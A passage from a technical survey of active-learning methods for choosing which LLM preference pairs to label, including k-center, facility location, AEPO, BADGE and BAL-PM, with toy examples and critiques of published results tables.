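$$\sum_i \max_{j \in S} w_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} = \exp\!\big(-\|f(x_i) - f(x_j)\|^2/\gamma\big),$$

where $f$ turns a prompt into a vector and $\gamma$ now sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. An isolated item can add at most 1 to the total. On the six prompts with $\gamma = 4$, B adds 2.56, D or E adds 1.78 and F adds 1.00, so the order is the same as ProbCover's.

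Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Experimental Design Framework for Label-Efficient Supervised Finetuning of Large Language Models*, compared k-center with facility location on language data. They chose prompts from a pool of 99,000, fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on the prompts with their written responses, and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on a sample of BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. The scores, in per cent, have standard errors of 0.1 to 0.7:

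| Test | Prompts | Random | k-center | Facility location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 20,000 | 44.3 | 43.8 | 45.1 |
| MMLU | 30,000 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 47.1 |
| MMLU | 45,000 | 46.0 | 46.3 | 47.6 |
| BBH | 20,000 | 39.0 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| BBH | 30,000 | 39.4 | 38.4 | 41.1 |
| BBH | 45,000 | 39.4 | 38.6 | 41.3 |

On BBH, k-center scored below random choice at every budget. Facility location with 45,000 prompts and a tuned $\gamma$ roughly matched random choice with 90,000, which scored 47.8 on MMLU and 40.5 on BBH. Bhatt and colleagues narrowed the range of $\gamma$ before labelling by checking that the gain from each new prompt did not collapse too early. All four values they then tried beat random choice at 45,000 prompts. A fixed cosine similarity, which needs no tuning, helped less.

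### What the distance should measure

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer has only prompts when choosing what to label, so measuring distance between prompts is natural. With preference pairs, the labeler judges the responses to a prompt.

A coverage rule might pick a question about tax law and a request for a limerick because the prompts are so different, but if the policy's two answers to the tax question differ only slightly in wording, the label for that pair will be close to random. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests that prompts differ a great deal in how useful they are for training. It ranks prompts by how much a reward model's predicted preferences vary among the responses. Training on the top 10% of prompts in a human-labelled version of UltraFeedback gave a win rate of 37.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of instruction following,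 slightly above the 36.5% peak from training on the full set. A rule that covers prompts evenly would also select prompts from the other 90%.

A developer can instead embed the prompt and a response together, which distinguishes between responses to the same prompt. But if the prompt is long, most of the embedded text is shared, so the distances may still mainly reflect the topic. Embeddings of meaning also represent small but important errors poorly. A correct solution and a copy with one wrong figure will probably have very similar embeddings, so a coverage rule will treat them as near-duplicates, even though comparing them could be more useful than most comparisons.

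The remaining option is to embed the pair as the difference between its two responses, as in the last column of the six-prompt table. Pairs of nearly identical responses then have vectors near zero, so labeling one such pair covers them all. However, swapping the responses reverses the sign of the vector without changing the comparison. F's difference of (−3, 0.41) is therefore the same comparison as (3, −0.41), which lies within 1.0 of C's (2.1, 0). Although F was the outlier of the pool by prompt position, its response difference shows that the judge would be weighing much the same thing as in C.

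If distances allow for the swap, greedy selection from A takes E and then D, and leaves F unlabelled at a distance of 1.1. If they do not, F appears to be 5.0 from A, and greedy selection takes F and then E. So if a developer forgets the sign, the order in which the responses were stored determines what gets labelled.

Measuring distance by response differences assumes that the judge weighs each feature the same way for every prompt. That is true in the invented pool, but in practice a judge may prefer brevity in a summary and dislike it in a proof. A label on the summary would then be of little use for predicting the judge's preference on the proof. A sensible distance would probably have to depend on both the prompt and the difference between the responses.

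### A coreset test on Llama-2

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, tested k-center selection with two of these distances. They bought scores for single responses, not verdicts on pairs, and used the scores to train a cheap evaluator that then built the preference data. Their pipeline has six steps:

1. Fine-tune Llama-2 7B on the highly rated part of a seed set of about 3,000 conversations.
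2. Have this model write four responses to each of 16,800 unlabelled prompts.
3. Choose some of the resulting 67,200 responses and ask a GPT model to score each from 0 to 5, with a justification.
4. Fine-tune the original Llama-2 on these scores to make a weak evaluator.
5. Let the evaluator score the remaining responses, and pair the best with the worst for each prompt.
6. Train the model from step 1 on these pairs with DPO.

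Training the policy directly on 1,700 purchased scores improved it by less than 0.1 points. Using the same scores to train an evaluator, which then labelled about 15,000 pairs, improved the policy by more than a point on both AlpacaEval 2.0 and MMLU (with five worked examples in the prompt).

The coreset rules are used in step 3. coresetIFT measures distance between prompts, and coresetEFT measures distance between texts that contain the prompt, the response and the scoring instructions. Under coresetIFT, all four responses to a prompt are at the same point, so the rule cannot distinguish between them. Using coresetIFT assumes that what the evaluator needs to learn depends mostly on the prompt.

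Chen and colleagues compared both rules with choosing the same model's responses at random. The table gives the change, in percentage points, from the step 1 model's scores, which were 3.15 on AlpacaEval 2.0, 43.11 on MMLU with five examples and 42.46 on MMLU with none. The standard deviation over nine runs is in brackets.

| Test | Labels | Random | coresetEFT | coresetIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
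| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 400 | +0.61 (0.53) | +0.54 (0.62) | +0.70 (0.40) |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 1,200 | +1.42 (0.50) | +0.99 (0.47) | +0.85 (0.56) |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 1,700 | +1.18 (0.57) | +1.24 (0.62) | +1.33 (0.56) |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 4,800 | +0.86 (0.77) | +0.73 (0.76) | +0.82 (0.50) |
| MMLU, five examples | 400 | −0.83 (0.39) | −0.04 (0.36) | −0.90 (0.62) |
| MMLU, five examples | 1,200 | +0.62 (0.56) | +1.02 (0.77) | +0.79 (0.46) |
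| MMLU, five examples | 1,700 | +1.00 (0.25) | +1.38 (0.26) | +1.26 (0.55) |
| MMLU, five examples | 4,800 | +1.20 (0.60) | +1.54 (0.51) | +1.54 (0.14) |
| MMLU, no examples | 400 | +0.19 (0.34) | +0.31 (0.23) | +0.02 (0.19) |
| MMLU, no examples | 1,200 | +0.35 (0.76) | +0.88 (0.55) | +0.35 (0.29) |
| MMLU, no examples | 1,700 | +0.10 (0.81) | −0.07 (1.58) | +0.54 (0.53) |
| MMLU, no examples | 4,800 | −0.23 (1.73) | +0.22 (1.08) | +0.45 (0.45) |

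Chen and colleagues estimate the benefit of active selection at roughly 0.33 to 0.6 points on MMLU when the budget is well chosen. Averaged over both rules and all four budgets, the benefit is about 0.3 points, which is smaller than most of the standard deviations. Averaging nine runs reduces the noise, but the runs use three seeds on each of three starting models, so they provide less evidence than nine independent trials. The most convincing gap is at 400 labels on five-example MMLU, where coresetEFT beat random choice by 0.79 points. Even there, coresetEFT only avoided a drop in score, and the other coreset rule did slightly worse than random choice.

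On AlpacaEval 2.0, random selection beat the coreset rules in five of the eight comparisons, including both at 1,200 labels and both at 4,800. AlpacaEval 2.0 is the only one of the three tests that compares whole responses, which preference training is supposed to improve, while MMLU mostly tests knowledge.

Chen and colleagues recommend coresetEFT for small budgets and coresetIFT for larger ones. This advice fits the table reasonably well, but they drew it from the same results, and picking the better of two rules at each budget will tend to beat a single random baseline even if neither rule helps. More labels also did not always produce a better policy. Between 1,700 and 4,800 labels, the gains on AlpacaEval 2.0 shrank under all three rules, although the evaluator kept getting more accurate. Chen and colleagues suspect that the policy was over-fitting to the evaluator. Whatever the reason,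 a selection rule could improve the evaluator without raising the final scores.

They also trained an evaluator off-policy, on GPT scores for the seed conversations. It improved the policy by 0.84 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, 0.02 on five-shot MMLU and 0.66 on zero-shot MMLU. They compared this with gains of 1.33, 1.26 and 0.54, which are the coresetIFT results at 1,700 labels (the caption names coresetEFT). Random on-policy responses gained 1.18 and 1.00 on the first two tests, so most of the advantage there came from using on-policy responses rather than from selecting among them.

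The off-policy evaluator was at a disadvantage, however, because most of the seed conversations were good. After scoring all 3,000, Chen and colleagues could train on only 200 if they wanted each score equally represented. A developer who already knew the rough quality of the seed data would need 500 labels instead of 3,000. Chen and colleagues report that, in that case, the off-policy evaluator can beat all three on-policy rules at a budget of 400.

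### Diverse responses to one prompt

Coverage can also operate within a single prompt. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, keep every prompt, sample up to 128 responses to each, and choose two for the judge. Their method, AEPO, looks for two responses that are typical of the sample but different from each other. With two responses per prompt, it maximises

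$$q(y_1) + q(y_2) - \lambda\, u(y_1, y_2), \qquad q(y) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y' \neq y} u(y, y'),$$

where $u$ is the similarity of two responses according to a sentence-embedding model, $N$ is the number of samples and $\lambda$ sets the weight of diversity. Jinnai and Honda call $q$ a measure of quality, because in tasks such as translation the output most similar to the others is often a good one. What it measures directly is agreement with the rest of the sample.

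Suppose a policy gives four answers to a factual question. Three agree, with similarities of 0.9 to each other, and the fourth differs, with a similarity of 0.4 to each of them. Each of the three has a $q$ of 0.55, and the fourth has a $q$ of 0.30. With $\lambda = 0$, the rule picks two that agree, for a total of 1.10, and the judge doesn't see the answer that differs. With $\lambda = 1$, two that agree score 1.10 − 0.90 = 0.20, while one of them paired with the fourth scores 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45. The rule therefore picks the mixed pair, and the judge compares the policy's usual answer with its main alternative. If the majority is wrong, this does little harm here, since the judge can still prefer the fourth answer.

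They trained Mistral 7B with DPO, using one reward model as the judge and two others, Eurus and PairRM, to compare the trained policy with the original. The main alternative to random choice was to have the judge score four or eight responses per prompt and keep the best and worst. To hold the number of scored responses constant, that method used half or a quarter of the prompts. The win rates, in per cent, are averages of three runs:

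| Prompts | Scored by | Random | Best and worst of 4 | Best and worst of 8 | AEPO, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | Eurus | 57.1 | 58.2 | 58.0 | 60.3 |
| AlpacaFarm | PairRM | 55.5 | 56.6 | 56.0 | 57.0 |
| Helpfulness | Eurus | 61.5 | 62.1 | 63.0 | 62.1 |
| Helpfulness | PairRM | 60.7 | 59.7 | 60.5 | 59.5 |
| Harmlessness | Eurus | 68.3 | 69.4 | 64.2 | 71.6 |
| Harmlessness | PairRM | 67.5 | 67.7 | 64.5 | 68.8 |

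AEPO gained about 3 points over random choice on AlpacaFarm and Harmlessness when scored by Eurus, and a bit over 1 point when scored by PairRM. These gains are larger than the standard deviations between runs, which were at most 0.9 points for these results. On Helpfulness, it gained 0.6 points with one scorer and lost 1.2 with the other. Jinnai and Honda suggest that a model can learn helpfulness from a few excellent examples but needs a wider range of ordinary ones to learn to avoid harm. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

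Diversity accounts for the gain on AlpacaFarm. With $\lambda = 0$, which selects for typicality alone, the Eurus win rate was 55.3%, below random choice. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, 1 and 2, it was 60.3%, 60.3% and 59.8%. Jinnai and Honda conclude that typicality and diversity both matter. Their results clearly show that typicality alone is harmful, but not how much it contributes when combined with diversity, since the largest $\lambda$ they tried did about as well as the other nonzero values and scored highest with PairRM.

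The improvement did not extend to four benchmarks outside the training task, where the $\lambda = 1$ policy scored 0.2 to 2.0 points below the one trained on random pairs, though these differences are within about one and a half standard errors. AEPO also shifts work from judging to generation. At 128 samples per prompt, 5,000 prompts require 640,000 responses, of which the judge evaluates 10,000.

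### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Few recent comparisons on preference data include a k-center rule. Oh and colleagues mention coresets as a classic approach but test only uncertainty, and none of Xu and colleagues' four baselines selects for diversity. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) borrowed several baselines from instruction tuning because it found few selection methods designed for preference data, and its datasets already had labels.

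The name "coreset" also makes tests harder to find. It originally meant a small subset on which a model trains almost as well as on the full dataset, and *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) notes that most coreset methods still assume access to the labels. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) includes a method called Coreset among eight rules for choosing which pairs to label for a reward model, but it approximates the full dataset in this older sense rather than minimising a covering radius.

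Choosing varied response differences seems to work better when combined with some measure of uncertainty, at least for training a reward model. Shen and colleagues tested selection rules with responses from three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. All the rules that need an embedding worked on differences between responses. In a two-dimensional illustration, Coreset chose varied comparisons but not always ones between responses of similar reward. With the language models, it did worse than a rule that looks for varied differences and also gives more weight to pairs where the preferred response is hard to predict. Without that weighting, the second rule also did worse than the weighted version.

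Some developers now use clustering to cut labelling costs without presenting it as active learning. *TaP* (2025) collected responses to every prompt from 65 models, enough for 2,080 pairs per prompt. It sorted each prompt's responses into five clusters and kept the response nearest each cluster's center, leaving ten possible pairs. In the cluster containing GPT-4's response, it kept that response instead, so that every prompt had at least one good answer. *AMPO* (2025) describes a related rule that takes the worst-rated response from each cluster, so that the policy learns to avoid several kinds of bad answer.

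## Uncertainty and diversity together: BADGE and Bayesian hybrids

On the pool of six prompts, the uncertainty rules use all three labels on A, B and C, while a coverage rule gives a label to F whether or not the model would learn anything from the judge's answer. Hybrid rules select pairs that are individually informative and not redundant with the rest of the batch. The best-known one for neural networks is BADGE, which Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019) designed for classification in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*. In theory it adapts easily to preference pairs, but nobody seems to have published a test of it on them. BAL-PM, a Bayesian method for preference pairs, has experimental results, though for a reward model and not for a policy.

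### Counting the same information twice

In the earlier example of near-duplicates, A and B each score 0.37 nats, but the two labels together provide only 0.51 because the first makes the second less informative. Adding the scores would give 0.74, more than the 0.69 nats of uncertainty about which model is right.

Suppose the developer is also unsure how the judge weighs some unrelated trait, and only D's label depends on it. That label gives 0.37 nats of information whether or not the judge has already labelled A. A and D therefore give 0.74 nats together, while A and B give only 0.51, even though A, B and D have the same individual score.

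Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, correct the double counting by scoring the whole batch at once. If $v_i$ is the verdict on pair $i$, the information that $b$ verdicts give about the model is

$$I(v_1,\dots,v_b;\theta) = H(v_1,\dots,v_b) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{b} h(p_{\theta,i})\Big].$$

The first term is the joint entropy of the verdicts, which is smaller when some verdicts can be predicted from others. The second term is a sum, because the verdicts are independent once we fix the model. A greedy algorithm that keeps adding the pair with the largest gain achieves at least 63% of the best possible score.

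Calculating the joint entropy takes a lot of computation. Ten pairs have 1,024 possible combinations of verdicts, and 128 pairs have about $3 \times 10^{38}$, so for larger batches the method has to estimate the entropy from a sample of combinations.

Kirsch and colleagues tested both versions on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after adding two slightly noisy copies of every image. Taking the ten highest individual scores each time did worse than random choice, while joint scoring still worked well. On the original images, joint scoring reached 95% accuracy with a median of 200 labels, compared with 250 for individual scoring.

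*Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) shows that joint scoring can still pick near-identical items where the labels are very noisy, because the noise weakens the penalty for repetition. Preference labels are often this noisy, especially for close pairs.

### How BADGE chooses a batch

BADGE needs only one model and never computes a joint entropy. It represents each item by the update its label would cause, and looks for a batch of large updates in different directions. The procedure is:

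1. Label a small random set and train the model on it.
2. For each unlabelled item, take the model's most probable label as a guess.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for that guess, using only the weights of the model's last layer. This vector is the item's gradient embedding.
4. Draw the first item of the batch uniformly at random.
5. Draw each further item with probability proportional to the squared distance from its embedding to the nearest one already in the batch.
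6. Buy labels for the batch, retrain the model from scratch, and go back to step 2.

Steps 4 and 5 are called k-means++ seeding, because their original purpose was to choose starting points for k-means clustering.

For a classifier, the gradient embedding has one block per class. If $z(x)$ is the input to the last layer and $p_i$ the predicted probability of class $i$, the block for class $i$ is

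$$(g_x)_i = \big(p_i - \mathbb{1}[i = \hat{y}]\big)\, z(x),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the guessed label and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is one for that class and zero for the others. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the multipliers are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the embedding is 0.37 times as long as $z(x)$. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it is only 0.02 times as long. Confident predictions therefore have short embeddings.

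Ash and colleagues prove that the guessed label gives the shortest gradient of any label. In the first example, the gradient would be 1.07 times as long as $z(x)$ if the second class were correct and 1.16 times if the third were. The embedding's length is therefore a lower bound on how far the real label will move the last layer.

Drawing by squared distance favours long embeddings, since two long vectors in different directions are far apart. Confident items all have embeddings close to zero. The batch may well include one of them, but the others are then close to a chosen item and are unlikely to be drawn.

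Greedy k-center picks the item farthest from the batch, so it will always pick a lone outlier next. k-means++ instead samples items with probability proportional to their squared distance from the batch. Suppose one item is 10 away from the batch and fifty others are 2 away. The outlier has a weight of 100 and the others have a combined weight of 200, so k-means++ picks one of the others with probability 2/3.

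### Results on classification

Ash and colleagues tested BADGE on three image datasets and four others, with three kinds of network and batches of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 labels. They ran each of the 33 resulting combinations five times. They compared BADGE with coreset selection, three uncertainty rules, random choice and a method that switches between coreset selection and an uncertainty rule.

Coreset selection often did better than uncertainty-based selection early in training, but worse later. BADGE generally matched whichever was doing better. Margin sampling, which picks the items whose two most probable classes are closest in probability, did as well as BADGE with batches of 100 or 1,000 but worse with batches of 10,000. Coreset selection did well with the largest batches, but it often did worse than random selection on harder data when the model was not a convolutional network, a type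 designed for images.

BADGE was seldom much better than the best alternative in any one setting, but developers using it did not have to know in advance which alternative would be best. It also has no hyperparameters to tune, which matters because trying another value usually means buying labels for different items. These comparisons covered only budgets at which accuracy was still improving. With enough labels, all the methods reached about the same accuracy.

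### The gradient embedding of a preference pair

Ash and colleagues work out the two-class case in an appendix, and a preference pair fits it if the item is the difference between the two responses. Suppose a reward model gives each response a score $r(x,y) = w \cdot \varphi(x,y)$, where $\varphi$ is a vector of features and $w$ holds the weights of the last layer. Write $\Delta = \varphi(x,y_1) - \varphi(x,y_2)$ and $p = \sigma(w \cdot \Delta)$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ is

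$$-(1-p)\,\Delta \ \text{ if the first response wins}, \qquad p\,\Delta \ \text{ if the second wins}.$$

BADGE guesses that the response with the higher score wins. Call it $y_a$, the other response $y_b$, and the predicted chance of the guess $\hat{p}$, which is at least one half. Both cases then have the same form:

$$g = -(1-\hat{p})\,\big(\varphi(x,y_a) - \varphi(x,y_b)\big).$$

We can drop the minus sign because it appears in every embedding and does not affect the distances. The embedding is then the feature difference between the predicted winner and the predicted loser, multiplied by one minus the winner's probability. Unless the prediction is a tie, swapping the two responses leaves the embedding unchanged, because the same response is still the predicted winner. This removes the dependence on stored order that affected plain feature differences in the coreset rules.

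In the pool of six, the first response is the predicted winner of every pair except C, whose probability is exactly 0.50. If we guess that the first response wins C as well, and k-means++ happens to draw C first, the chances for the second draw are:

| Pair | Feature difference | One minus winner's probability | Embedding | Squared distance from C | Chance of the next label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
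| A | (2, 0.08) | 0.48 | (0.96, 0.04) | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| B | (2, 0.20) | 0.45 | (0.90, 0.09) | 0.03 | 0.4% |
| C | (2.1, 0) | 0.50 | (1.05, 0) | – | – |
| D | (−1, 0.85) | 0.30 | (−0.30, 0.26) | 1.89 | 23% |
| E | (−1, 2.20) | 0.10 | (−0.10, 0.22) | 1.37 | 16% |
| F | (−3, 0.41) | 0.40 | (−1.20, 0.16) | 5.09 | 61% |

The second label has under a 1% chance of going to A or B, although both are among the most uncertain pairs in the pool. If it goes to F, the third label has a 59% chance of going to E and only a 2% chance of going to A or B.

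But these figures depend on which of C's responses we guess wins. If we guess the second, C's embedding becomes (−1.05, 0), and the next label has an 83% chance of going to A or B and a 0.5% chance of going to F. Ash and colleagues' convention for exact ties would produce this second result if a win for the first response counts as the positive class.

Exact ties are rare, but near-ties cause the same problem. A pair with a difference of (2, 0.08) and one with (2, −0.08) are almost the same comparison, yet their predicted winners differ, so their embeddings point in nearly opposite directions. BADGE would treat these near-duplicates as very different, and they are among the most uncertain pairs, where embeddings tend to be longest.

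A simple fix is to measure the distances to an embedding and to its reverse, and use the shorter one. The chance of A or B is then about 2% whichever way we guess for C.

A determinantal point process would also work. It picks a batch with probability proportional to the squared volume that the embeddings span, and reversing an embedding doesn't change this volume. Ash and colleagues considered this method first, but chose k-means++ because it gave similar accuracy and ran much faster. For preference pairs, the slower method might be worth reconsidering.

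### Gradients of a whole policy

DPO has no separate reward model, so the embedding has to come from the policy. The loss depends on the implicit reward margin, and the reference model is fixed, so its gradient is zero. The counterpart of the formula above, again without the minus sign, is

$$g = \beta\,(1-\hat{p})\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_a \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_b \mid x)\big).$$

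The feature difference is now a difference between two gradients, each giving the direction in which to move the weights to make one response more likely. Before training, the model's guess about which response is preferred is a tie for every pair, so a margin rule cannot rank the pairs. BADGE can still distinguish between them because their embeddings differ in length, but the directions of the embeddings in the first batch depend on how the developer breaks ties.

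For a reward model whose last layer has 4,000 weights, an embedding has 4,000 numbers. A policy's last layer is much larger because it has to score every token in the vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens and 4,000 weights per token, it has 400 million weights. A gradient over all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter policy is larger still. At two bytes per number, it takes 16 gigabytes, and the gradients for a pool of 2,048 pairs take about 33 terabytes.

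ActiveDPO, by Lin and colleagues, also selects by policy gradients and reduces the storage in two ways. It uses LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights, so the gradient is 1 to 2% of full size. It then compresses the gradient by random projection to, for example, 8,192 numbers, which roughly preserves the inner products between gradients and hence the distances. The whole pool would then fit into about 34 megabytes.

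This saves more storage than time, because each pair still needs its own backward pass through the policy. Scoring 2,048 pairs to choose 128 takes about sixteen times as many gradient computations as one training pass over the chosen pairs. If the responses are on-policy, the developer must also generate new responses and recompute their embeddings after each update.

### Where gradient embeddings mislead

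Because BADGE uses a guessed label, it underestimates the gradient when the policy is confidently wrong. In the toy pool, E has an embedding of length 0.24, but if the judge prefers the second response, the actual gradient has a length of 2.18, nine times as long. Muldrew and colleagues designed their certainty rule to find these cases. A batch method that uses the guessed label will mostly miss them, except when one is far enough from the rest of the batch to be drawn anyway.

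In *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) consider both possible verdicts instead of guessing one. They calculate the size of the DPO gradient under each verdict, then divide the mean of the two sizes by their standard deviation, a ratio investors use to compare returns with risk. They report win rates up to 5% better than the baseline, using less than 18% of the available training pairs.

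This ratio seems to discard most of the information the gradients could add. Under DPO, the two possible gradients lie along the same line, and their lengths are $(1-p)N$ and $pN$, where $N$ is the same for both. If the verdicts are equally likely and size is measured by length, the mean is $N/2$, the standard deviation is $N|p - 0.5|$, and the ratio is $1/|2p-1|$. $N$ cancels, so ranking by this ratio is the same as ranking by smallest margin. The paper's second version of the ratio weights each verdict by the policy's prediction. The ratio becomes $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}/|2p-1|$, which gives the same order. Both versions also score pairs one at a time, so they would rank C, A and B first in the toy pool.

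Response length distorts gradients as well as entropy, because a response's gradient is also a sum over its tokens. If the token gradients point in unrelated directions, a 200-token response will have a gradient with about twice the norm of a 50-token response's, whether or not the judge's verdict would improve the policy more. If the loss averages over tokens, the longer response's gradient will have about half the norm. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that longer texts give smaller gradients, and they scale every gradient to the same norm so that their rule does not favour short answers. In BADGE, scaling the finished embedding this way would also remove the factor $1-\hat{p}$, which carries all the information about uncertainty. A developer would have to scale the difference between the two gradients first and then multiply by $1-\hat{p}$.

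BADGE also cannot distinguish uncertainty that a label would reduce from uncertainty that remains because two responses are equally good. Two equally good poems share few words, so the difference between their gradients is probably large, which makes the pair's embedding long even if labeling the pair would not improve the policy.

Only experiments could show how much these problems matter, and as of October 2026 none appear to have tested BADGE on language-model preference data, whether on-policy or off-policy. *Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling* (2020) describes BADGE for classifiers built on language models, but these assign each text a class and do not write the texts they learn from. The original BADGE results cannot settle the question either, because Ash and colleagues trained their networks until they fitted more than 99% of the image labels. Image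 labels are mostly consistent, but fitting preference labels that closely would mean fitting a good deal of noise.

The closest evidence comes from reward models. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) compares selection rules on Anthropic HH, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, adding 50 labels at a time and averaging over 50 runs. A rule that spreads its choices over the feature space without looking at labels did well early but then improved little. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but ended about level with the paper's own method, which led throughout. Ash and colleagues saw the same pattern with images, and a hybrid ought to help in that situation. Shen and colleagues likewise found that selecting for varied differences worked better when unpredictable pairs got extra weight. Neither reward-model study shows that BADGE's way of combining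 uncertainty and diversity would work, least of all on a policy's own responses.

### How BAL-PM combines the two

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, start from BALD, the disagreement score that Houlsby and colleagues introduced. Their method, BAL-PM, selects the pair that maximises

$$\hat{U}(x,y_1,y_2) + \lambda\,\hat{H}\big(X_{\text{chosen}} \cup \{x\}\big).$$

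The first term is the BALD score, which estimates the epistemic uncertainty about the pair. The second is the entropy of the distribution of chosen prompts after $x$ is added, weighted by $\lambda$.

The entropy in BAL-PM measures how widely the chosen prompts are spread, and calculating it does not involve sampling any responses. The predictive entropy of the policy instead measures how varied the responses to one prompt are. In BAL-PM, a prompt can score highly if nothing like it is in the training set yet and scores poorly if the developer has already chosen several similar ones, whether or not the policy's responses to it vary.

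To estimate disagreement, Melo and colleagues keep a language model frozen and train an ensemble of small networks on its internal representations. They estimate the entropy from distances between prompts in the same representation. Dropping the parts that are the same for every candidate leaves a score for each prompt:

$$e(x) = \log D(x) - \frac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big).$$

$D(x)$ is twice the distance from the prompt to its $k$-th nearest neighbor among all the prompts, chosen or not, with $k = 13$. $n(x)$ is the number of chosen prompts within $D(x)/2$ of the prompt. The digamma function $\psi$ grows roughly like a logarithm. With $d = 1$, the first chosen neighbor lowers the score by 1, the second by a half and the third by a third.

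In theory, $d$ is the dimension of the representation space, which can be in the thousands. At $d = 4096$, the first chosen neighbor would lower the score by only 0.0002, so the score would be almost entirely $\log D(x)$, which doesn't depend on how many similar prompts the batch already contains. Melo and colleagues instead tuned $d$ and found that small values often worked better. In practice, $d$ therefore controls how strongly the rule avoids crowded areas, and the score is fairly loosely related to a true entropy.

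On the six-prompt pool, $\log D(x)$ computed from only the nearest neighbor is 0.69 for A to E and 3.64 for F. At the team's weight of 0.01, F gains 0.03 nats over the others. This exceeds the 0.020 nats of information expected from a label when two models predict 0.40 and 0.60, so even a small weight can change the ranking. Like k-center, BAL-PM therefore tends to favor outliers, and the team acknowledges that nonsensical prompts could receive high scores.

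Within a batch, BAL-PM updates the counts of chosen neighbors after every choice but does not update the disagreement scores. Large batches therefore take little compute, but the method only detects redundancy that shows up in the prompts. If two unrelated posts each have a short and a long summary, both labels might mainly reveal whether the judge likes brevity, but choosing one pair doesn't lower the other's score.

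### Label savings on Reddit summaries

Melo and colleagues tested the method on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts that people had already compared. The pool had about 92,000 pairs but only about 14,000 different prompts, or between six and seven pairs per prompt on average. They added 320 labels per round for 75 rounds and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. They measured the log-likelihood that the reward model assigned to the human choices on held-out Reddit posts and on CNN/DM, a set of news articles not used in training.

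BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random choice on Reddit and 68% fewer on the news articles. BALD alone was no better than random choice on Reddit, though it helped on the news articles. Only about 70% of the prompts in a typical BALD batch were distinct, and the first batch included some prompts more than ten times. Nearly all the prompts in BAL-PM's batches were distinct for most of training. The reduction in labels on Reddit stayed at 31 to 33% when the frozen model had 70 or 140 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, and the larger models did not help BALD.

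Removing either term made the results worse, as did replacing epistemic uncertainty with the uncertainty of the average prediction, which doesn't separate noise from what the model could still learn. BADGE may have the same problem, because its factor $1-\hat{p}$ doesn't separate them either.

The team also compared BAL-PM with three methods that add randomness to BALD's choices, and it beat all of them on both datasets. An appendix adds several further baselines:

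| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Disagreement between dropout masks of one network | Best of these baselines, behind BAL-PM |
| Responses with extreme predicted rewards | Mixed |
| BALD, but preferring prompts similar to those already chosen | Poor |
| Text that the frozen model finds predictable | Poor |

The similar-prompts rule reverses the entropy term and did poorly, which supports choosing varied prompts. Adding the entropy term to the dropout and extreme-reward rules improved both. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from spreading labels over prompts and does not depend on the exact measure of uncertainty. The comparisons did not include BADGE or k-center, so they do not show whether a simpler method of spreading labels would have done as well.

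The size of the savings is probably due in part to the dataset. It has six or seven pairs per prompt, so a rule that avoids repeats can easily cut a lot of redundancy. The rule would help less in a pool with one pair per prompt, unless many of the prompts were near-duplicates. BAL-PM also matched a reward model trained on all 92,858 labels while using only about 24,000, but some of that gap may reflect how repetitive the full dataset is.

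The savings also don't count 33,083 additional labelled pairs, which Melo and colleagues used to decide when to stop training and to tune the settings. That is more than BAL-PM selected in the whole experiment. Random selection used the same pairs to decide when to stop, but it has no settings to tune. BAL-PM still performed well when the weight $\lambda$ was ten times larger or smaller, so a developer with fewer spare labels could probably choose a reasonable value.

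Each experiment takes about a day on one GPU, after a few hours to extract the representations from the 7-billion-parameter model. The computation is this small because the language model and the responses never change. With on-policy responses, the developer would have to generate and process new ones as the policy learned.

Melo and colleagues did not train a language-model policy with the resulting reward models. They cite earlier work in which better reward models led to better policies, and add a small simulation in which prompts and responses are numbers between 0 and 1. In the simulation, a higher log-likelihood went with a higher win rate. The link between reward-model quality and policy quality can be weaker with real language models. Chen and colleagues found that their evaluator kept getting more accurate while the policy's gains on AlpacaEval 2.0 shrank.

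## Optimal design: choosing the batch that pins down the reward

BADGE combines uncertainty and variety in one vector, while BAL-PM scores them separately and adds the scores. Optimal design accounts for both by choosing the batch whose labels would determine the reward most precisely. Statisticians developed the method to decide which measurements to make in an experiment, and Kiefer and Wolfowitz published foundational work on it in 1960. Applying it to preference pairs requires a model of the reward, usually the one used in the pool of six, where the reward is a weighted sum of features. Determining the reward then means determining the weights.

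### How much one comparison reveals

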